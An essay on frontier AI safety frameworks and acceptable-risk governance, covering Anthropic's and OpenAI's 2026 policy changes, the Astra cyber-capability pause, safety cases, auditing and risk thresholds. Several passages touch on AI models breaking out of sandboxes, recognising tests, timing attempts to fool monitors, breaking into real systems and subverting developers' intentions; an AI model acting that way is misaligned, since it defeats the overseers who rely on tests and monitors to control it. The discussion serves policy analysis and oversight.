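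Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it publishes goals for improving its safeguards, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. In its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It promises to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk rivals have already created. If it uses that comparison with rivals to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

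Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also found a specific list of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

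GovAI cautiously accepts the change because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company will not keep. It thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

One reply to GovAI is that a pledge to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. A company that will stop only if its rivals do has promised little more than it would have done anyway. The old pledge also gave employees and journalists a definite commitment to hold Anthropic to, whereas a company can publish a thorough Risk Report and still go ahead with a dangerous model. GovAI's argument is good if Anthropic would have broken the pledge, but nobody knows whether it would have, because it changed the pledge before the situation it feared arose.

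Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could, for example, do the work of its entire research staff at a competitive cost. Suppose it builds one and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained:

- If there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can make the argument. If a rival then catches up, this duty ends, even though Anthropic's model is no safer than before.
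- If every rival with such a model can make the argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If one of those rivals cannot make it, neither promise applies.

So the least careful company in the group can determine whether Anthropic has to wait. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that would be at its discretion.

### Can a level set by rivals drift?

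OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

These conditions rule out copying the worst company, but they could still let a company weaken its safeguards while remaining safer than its rivals. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could argue that 80 percent is enough, since attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival's safeguards later stopped only 30 percent, OpenAI might be able to defend a level of 50 percent.

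The reasoning behind this is called marginal risk analysis. A company asks how much risk its model adds to the risk that other models already impose, and not how much risk there is in total. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can use an equally dangerous one elsewhere. It works less well when everyone does it. Suppose each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk. After 15 such releases:

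1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

The risk has doubled, even though no single release looked important and every company followed its own rule. Comparing a new model with rivals' models comes close to Starr's mistake of assuming that people accept the risks they already face, and here those risks may be only a few months old.

Google DeepMind lets the comparison with other companies affect its decisions on misuse and security. It may also accept a lower level of security if other companies protect similar models no better. For models that could fully automate its AI research, it recommends very strong protection against theft but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. This is a fair point, since a thief needs only one poorly protected model, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

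But companies can also copy each other's better practices. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing threats drew partly on Meta's framework. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it does not necessarily promise to delay a model in the meantime. So a level of safety that depends on competitors can rise as well as fall, though it probably rises most easily when the improvement is inexpensive.

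The clauses show only that drift is possible. Anthropic's rewrite is the clearest case of a company weakening a commitment because of what its rivals might do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also offers some evidence about OpenAI, mentioning reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition might explain this, but so might better automated tests, which OpenAI described as a way to keep up with more frequent releases.

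### What the companies did in 2026

The frameworks had their hardest test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic each found that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was also preparing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework already required it to "halt further development" in such a case until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore published the threshold and the consequence in advance, but not the standard that would let development continue.

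OpenAI worked out much of that standard over the following weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to be moved to more secure systems, while some training and testing continued because it already met the new requirements.

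The framework can be read either way on whether this amounted to halting development. A strict reader would expect all work on Astra to stop until OpenAI had settled the whole standard. A more lenient reader would say that OpenAI specified safeguards for each kind of work before letting it continue, and had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but had not done so by 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the framework as the document OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to ship, so OpenAI was revising that document while assessing a model under it.

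The hold on the largest training run is different because OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended and planned to get it from smaller runs. OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. It restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

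Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. The framework allows a Critical model to go on sale once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But the 2025 framework gave example safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. An outsider who read it in July could have predicted that OpenAI would slow down, but not when it would start again or what it would consider safe enough to sell.

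In February, before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could greatly automate AI research. If it could, the policy required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed this threshold, but in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model. Anthropic had published the threshold and its consequence beforehand, but there was no fixed test for whether a model had crossed it.

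In July Anthropic revised its current threshold for automated research. One way for a model to cross it is to help double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research twice as productive but a shortage of chips halved the pace again, because overall progress would not have accelerated. This may well be sensible, but both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the threshold, so it was also deciding when its own duties begin.

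### Did the frameworks hold the companies back?

The evidence that OpenAI took its framework seriously is fairly strong. It gave up two weeks of training and delayed other research at what it called "great cost". Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff must normally pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A company that treated its framework as publicity would probably have announced some of these measures but done less. OpenAI's concern that Astra might be Critical also came from its own tests against a threshold it had published more than a year earlier.

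However, the break-ins happened at about the same time. OpenAI gives both developments as reasons for slowing down, and its first pauses came straight after the incident. It might have taken many of the same steps without a framework, to reassure customers or avoid new laws. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the decision about Astra and the response to the incident as parts of the same effort, and nobody outside the company can easily separate their effects.

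OpenAI held back the largest run partly to gather evidence of alignment, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. This also complicates the argument that companies do only what their rules require, because discretion made OpenAI more cautious than its published rules alone would have made it. However, OpenAI also decided for itself when it had been cautious enough.

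A better test of drift would be whether a company held to its level for a long time while a rival that did not wait took its customers. A two-week pause is too short to test this. Anthropic has said that it might not hold to its level in such a case, and OpenAI has kept the option of relaxing its safeguards. The frameworks seem to have affected how carefully these companies work, and perhaps when they release a model. There is much less evidence that the frameworks fix how much risk a company will accept once waiting becomes expensive.

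Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide.

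## Can anyone check a procedure without an agreed level?

Anthropic recommends that third parties judge an AI developer's case for safety. Without an agreed level of risk, they can still check whether the developer followed its procedure and did the work competently. They need an agreed level only to judge whether the result is safe enough.

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model. The developer's policy requires 1,000 test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to see whether the model breaks out. A committee must then consider the results. The model never breaks out, and the committee approves it.

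To find out whether the company followed its procedure, the checker mostly needs the policy, the test logs and the minutes. The checker may find that some test runs never took place, or that a committee met after staff had started using the model.

Judging competence takes more expertise. The model may have recognised that it was in a test, or the engineers may have withheld the tools that make a breakout easiest. The checker can also examine the statistics. If every run carries the same risk and the runs are independent, a clean record over n runs shows with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 3/n:

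3/1,000 = 0.3 percent

If staff then run the model a million times a year, the clean record is consistent with up to 3,000 breakouts a year. A committee that called breakouts "practically impossible" was therefore wrong, and the checker can show this without deciding how many breakouts are acceptable.

Whether a risk of 0.3 percent is safe enough depends on the acceptable level, but a rough level is sometimes enough to decide. If everyone concerned would set the limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, a risk of 1 in 100 is too high for all of them. The checker can decide unless the estimate falls inside the disputed range.

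The level also affects how much testing is enough. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. If no level has been agreed, a checker can hold the company to its own claim, provided the claim is definite.

### Safety cases

In some industries, companies must put their claims in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died.

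A safety case has a top claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each of those. The developer's might look like this:

1. The model is safe enough for staff to use for programming over the next six months. This is the top claim.
2. The model rarely tries to break out. In tests it tried once in every 1,000 tasks.
3. A monitoring program notices nearly every attempt. In tests it missed 1 in 100.
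4. Staff can stop the model before it does any damage. They have practised this.

An assessor looks for ways in which the argument could fail. She might doubt the evidence, find that staff also use the model for jobs the case does not cover, or question how the claims fit together. Suppose staff give the model a million tasks. If the monitor is as good at noticing real attempts as it was in the tests, the number it misses is:

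1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10

But the model might make its attempts mainly when the monitor is easiest to fool. If the monitor then missed half of them, the estimate would be 500, not 10. The assessor can make the company show why 10 is the better estimate, and can reject the case if the company has no good answer.

She cannot conclude "safe enough" from "10" in the same way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with not posing "unacceptable risk", so the top claim needs a criterion for which risks are acceptable. For British offshore installations, the law sets that criterion. An operator may not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted its safety case, and HSE considers whether the operator has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. An inspector can therefore reject even a well-written case because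 the operator left out an affordable safeguard.

A developer could instead claim only that the risk is small and let readers decide whether it is acceptable. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) reviewed the argument. Outsiders can usefully test such a claim, but one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million.

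Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that quantifying AI's risks gives false certainty, because the technology changes quickly and its effects vary from place to place. He would rather have the people concerned judge the risks through social and political dialogue. That may be a good way to choose a criterion, and the criterion need not be a number, as the British duty shows. But the dialogue must still reach a conclusion that an assessor can apply.

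### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

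The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The design flaw was decades old, and the safety case was meant to find it.

BAE's engineers listed the duct as a hazard. But when they presented the work as finished in 2004, they had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the duct. Haddon-Cave found that they had not told the ministry how much was unfinished. The ministry's team later classified the duct as a "tolerable" risk without a proper assessment. QinetiQ's staff supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

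Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the work into a box-ticking exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for the second version of the safety case at more than £3 million.

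The ministry already had categories for tolerable and intolerable risks. The main problem was that nobody had competently worked out which category the duct belonged in. An adviser who had read the reports and asked why so many hazards were still open could have stopped the sign-off without taking a position on acceptable risk.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of "paper safety" and of audits that covered only process. His review had recommended the name "Risk Cases" instead of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly worried that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she had given the Nimrod too much weight and that published data from the North Sea did not support her criticism.

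Wilkinson is right that one crash is weak evidence against a whole method. But North Sea operators have to satisfy a separate body, HSE, whereas the Ministry of Defence both wanted to fly the Nimrod and approved its safety case. An AI developer that approves its own safety cases is in much the same position as the ministry.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can appear as models become more capable.

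The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives some of the details. Several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each training run's safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

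The vetoes could make a real difference. Suppose three reviewers would each refuse 20 percent of dangerous runs. If they judged independently, the share that went ahead would fall from 80 percent to about half:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

In practice they work for the same company and read the same documents, so they will tend to miss the same things.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company both writes these arguments and decides for itself whether a model's combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access.

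### Why do companies comply on paper?

Researchers had studied failures like the Nimrod's in other fields. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they check its system of control, for example whether it has a policy, a responsible manager and records. Managers then put their effort into whatever the auditors can check. Power's evidence, mainly case studies and documents, makes this mechanism plausible but does not show how often auditing makes the real work worse.

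The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but it was vague and left employers unsure how to prove that they had complied. They responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to these structures, and often inferred that an employer was fair because it had them. Employers had thus helped to define the law they were supposed to obey. The opinions are good evidence of how judges reasoned, but not of how much discrimination took place.

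The same could happen with AI. If companies' safety frameworks become similar, a court may treat their common features as proof of reasonable care.

American courts and prosecutors often treat a firm more leniently if it has a compliance programme, but they find it hard to tell a real programme from a cosmetic one. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that this gives firms an incentive to buy the cheapest programme that looks convincing. A firm may likewise meet a planning duty with a cheap plan that calls for no changes. Krawiec reviewed existing studies of measures such as ethics codes and found little evidence that they reduced misconduct. Her review is a reason not to give firms credit for having a programme, but the studies had limits, so it does not prove that programmes never work.

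Some procedures seem to work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and black employees into management, but making particular people or committees responsible for progress did more. It is very uncertain whether this carries over to AI safety, but if it does, holding OpenAI's managers responsible for their training runs may do more good than the documents.

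### Making compliance harder to fake

The simplest remedy is to publish the reasons for a decision. An outsider who reads a full safety case may notice a hazard that everyone at the company overlooked. But the company has to leave out some information that would help attackers, and it can be tempted to leave out embarrassing information too.

A regulator can also stop firms from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory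 met the limit, and the factories also polluted less. This is unusually strong evidence that independence matters, but these auditors could measure emissions against a legal limit.

Employees may know of dangers that the auditors missed. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on severe risks when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Staff do not need to show that the company broke its own framework, so an engineer could report a danger that the company had documented and accepted.

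In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking about risks. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right about the motive, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

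Incident reports are harder to dispute. Suppose a company estimates that a model will break out in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and it breaks out three times in the next 1,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more breakouts would be about 1 in 6,500, so a checker can conclude that the estimate was almost certainly too low. This method works well for failures that happen fairly often without killing anyone, but badly for disasters, because nobody should wait for several of them to test an estimate.

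### Can a regulator or a court reject a careful decision?

Suppose a developer follows its procedure, tests its model well, estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and goes ahead. A regulator who thinks this is too risky will need a legal ground for saying so.

HSE could point to a reasonably practicable safeguard that an offshore operator had left out. The European Commission would have to defend its own view of the risk. California's attorney general can only penalise violations, such as a broken promise. An American agency with the power to intervene must still give a court its reasons, and in the benzene case it was not enough that the substance was a known carcinogen without a finding of significant risk.

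A regulator will seldom make its case just by saying "we think this is too dangerous." It has a stronger case if it can show that the developer's estimate depends on a bad assumption.

Two cases from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, show that judges treat missing procedures differently from risky decisions. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue. Citigroup's directors did have a system for overseeing risk, but the bank lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. In 2009 another Delaware court dismissed claims that the directors should have heeded the warning signs, because it would not second-guess a business risk.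 These rules protect shareholders, but the contrast suggests that courts may be reluctant to judge how much risk a developer takes.

People who have suffered harm can ask a court for more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage, even though tug owners had not generally adopted radios. A whole industry could be too slow, he reasoned, so its customs did not settle what was reasonable. He later suggested that an owner is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

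B < P × L

A $5 million safeguard that would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in damage would pass this test, since the expected damage is $10 million. A judge who applied the test could find against a developer even if its records were perfect. But the judge would normally rule only after the damage had happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### Auditors inside AI companies

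Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, and the risk also depends heavily on the company's own controls, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access.

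METR had already piloted a broader kind of assessment, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before they answer. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide the access and the computing credits.

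In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agreed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

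The consulting firm Accenture is less obviously independent. Anthropic pays for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and the study in Gujarat supports their argument.

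OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for instance, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

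Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The number of assessors is another limit. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

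More access and more staff would help these evaluators judge whether a company did its work properly. They would not provide a standard for accepting the risk, and most of the current arrangements lack one:

| Who checks | What they examine | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The company's claims and METR's own judgment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims, for example that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions | Whether the evidence supports each claim |
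| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | No pass mark; METR looks for failures that OpenAI's tests missed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | No pass mark; the findings mainly help OpenAI's researchers |
| Examiners in an American proposal of November 2026 | Whether safeguards match a model's hazard level | Safeguards set by the government |

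Apollo's task is the best defined. Its researchers might find that training did encourage subversion, and that finding would be important whatever level of risk anyone accepts.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out how the institute, a British government body that tests models, will help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. An auditor could then compare a company with its peers, as HSE's inspectors do. But the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so a company could disagree with the practice and carry on as before.

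*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that US government agencies and national laboratories sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Examiners stationed inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place. An examiner could then fail a company that had followed its own procedure perfectly, and could cite a public rule if the company objected.

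## Could a limit for AI risk be set, and by whom?

Before an examiner can fail an AI company under a public rule, somebody has to write the rule. Whoever writes it has to choose what to limit, how strict to be, and which estimate of the risk to believe. They also need the authority to make other people accept those choices.

### What does each kind of limit leave open?

Suppose a government worries that criminals will use a model to attack hospital computers and that patients will die. It could write a limit in any of these ways:

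| Kind of limit | Example | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | No model may cause an attack that kills more than 50 people | How likely such an attack may be |
| Capability threshold | A model that can break into 50 of 100 simulated hospital networks needs extra safeguards | How much risk comes from a model just below the line, and how good the safeguards must be |
| Risk threshold | The chance of an attack that kills 50 or more people must stay below 1 in 5,000 a year | Whose estimate of the chance counts |

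Only the risk threshold sets an acceptable level of harm. It is also the hardest to check, because engineers can count the networks a model breaks into but cannot observe a probability of 1 in 5,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns a different use to each kind of measure. The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to risk, but anyone can measure it early, so it can help identify which models to examine more closely. Capabilities are a better guide and can trigger extra safeguards. In theory, a risk threshold should determine whether those safeguards are enough, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a company or regulator to depend on.

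### From an acceptable risk to a test score

Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold mostly in the background, to help decide where the capability thresholds should go. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose which scenarios the limit covers, such as an attack on hospitals.
2. Choose the acceptable level of risk.
3. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from what an AI model can do to the harm.
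4. Use the risk model to find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
5. Rely mainly on that capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model.

For example, suppose analysts think that a model able to break into 50 of the 100 networks would lead to 20 serious attempts a year. The safeguards let through 1 attempt in 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those that get through kills 50 or more people. The chance of such an attack in a year is then about:

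20 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/5,000

This model is exactly at the limit. If a model that could break into 90 networks attracted 200 attempts, its safeguards would have to be ten times better. The company now has a reason for setting its threshold at 50, and an outsider can challenge any of the numbers behind it.

The second step is the hard one, and Koessler and colleagues divide it into three trade-offs. The decision-maker must weigh the harm against the benefits, since people might accept more risk from a model that also finds new medicines. It must decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, as British inspectors do with their disproportion factor. It must also decide how to treat uncertainty about the harms, benefits and costs, for instance by using a cautious estimate instead of the most likely one.

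They see several advantages in making these choices beforehand. A company that has already written down a limit of 1 in 5,000 will find it harder to persuade itself that 1 in 500 is fine once a model is ready to release. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently, instead of paying millions to remove a tiny risk while neglecting a larger one. And because the limit doesn't specify which safeguards to use, engineers can switch to better methods when they find them.

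But the risk estimates are poor, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it could do harm. A numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues count the difficult value judgments as another disadvantage. I give that objection less weight, because a company that picks 50 networks without mentioning deaths makes the same judgments but doesn't state them.

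They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. Companies should start experimenting with thresholds, but regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define them. Using thresholds only to inform decisions seems sensible for a company that is still learning, but it would give an examiner little to work with, because a company could exceed the limit and still say that it followed the advice. A regulator could avoid this by making the resulting capability threshold binding and publishing the risk threshold as the reason for it.

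Public bodies already use risk thresholds in other fields, and these thresholds can account for more than the total number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

Two years later, choosing scenarios was still a problem. In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse remained immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations did not list misuse scenarios systematically. The review covers both setting criteria and accepting risk, but deliberately proposes no solutions. It sorts open problems into a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation. A dispute over how many deaths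 are acceptable does not fit easily into any of these categories, since it could continue even if scientists agreed on all the facts and companies followed every standard.

### Ten developers at the limit

Suppose a government takes the British criterion for industrial sites and applies it to AI companies. Each may run a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Ten companies all operate exactly at the limit. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is:

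1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1/500

Over 20 years it is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 4 percent

With 30 companies it would be about 11 percent. Every company would have obeyed the law throughout.

Accidents at AI companies may well not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and might all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, all ten companies would have an accident in the same year or none would. The chance of any accident in a given year would then be only 1 in 5,000, but ten would happen that year. The expected number of accidents is one every 500 years whether or not they are independent.

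If the government set a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the whole country, ten companies with equal shares could each have only 1 in 50,000. The government would also need a rule for new companies, because an eleventh would either reduce the others' shares or have to stay out.

Aviation shows why the unit of a risk limit matters. Koessler and colleagues cite an American guideline that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, one such kind of failure exactly at the limit would happen about once in 20 years. If traffic doubled, it would happen about once in ten. A limit per task or per model would let the total risk from AI grow in the same way, and the use of AI has been growing much faster than air travel.

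### What if the estimates differ a thousandfold?

So far we have assumed that everyone knows how risky each company is. Now suppose the company's own analysts put the chance of a deadly accident at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and outside researchers put it at 1 in 1,000. The company would easily meet the limit of 1 in 5,000 by its analysts' estimate but exceed it by the researchers' estimate.

The regulator could average the two estimates, but the result depends on the kind of average. The company fails with the ordinary average, about 1 in 2,000, but passes with the geometric mean, about 1 in 32,000, which some statisticians prefer for numbers that differ by large factors. The regulator could instead always use the highest credible estimate, but then opponents would need only one pessimistic expert to block a model. If it always used the developer's estimate, the limit would restrain almost nobody.

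So a government that publishes a number also has to publish a rule for choosing between estimates, which is the third trade-off Koessler and colleagues describe. The number can still be of some use while the estimates are bad, because a company that claims a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 has to explain which step in the chain of events makes the harm so unlikely, and an outside evaluator may be able to test that step. Two sides whose overall estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 might disagree about only one assumption, such as whether criminals could remove the safeguards.

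### How much AI risk do people say they would accept?

A government could also ask people what level of AI risk they would accept. Most surveys about AI ask something else, usually how likely a disaster is or whether development should slow down.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, the median probability given for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Both figures are forecasts, so a researcher who answers 5 percent may still think that chance is outrageous, and we can't infer from Amodei's figure what chance he would consider low enough to continue.

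The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, came closer to the question in 2025, when it surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. But "proven safe" does not specify an acceptable level of risk, and respondents may have had very different standards of proof in mind. An exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026 is even less helpful. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in the poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure would also include people worried about electricity bills.

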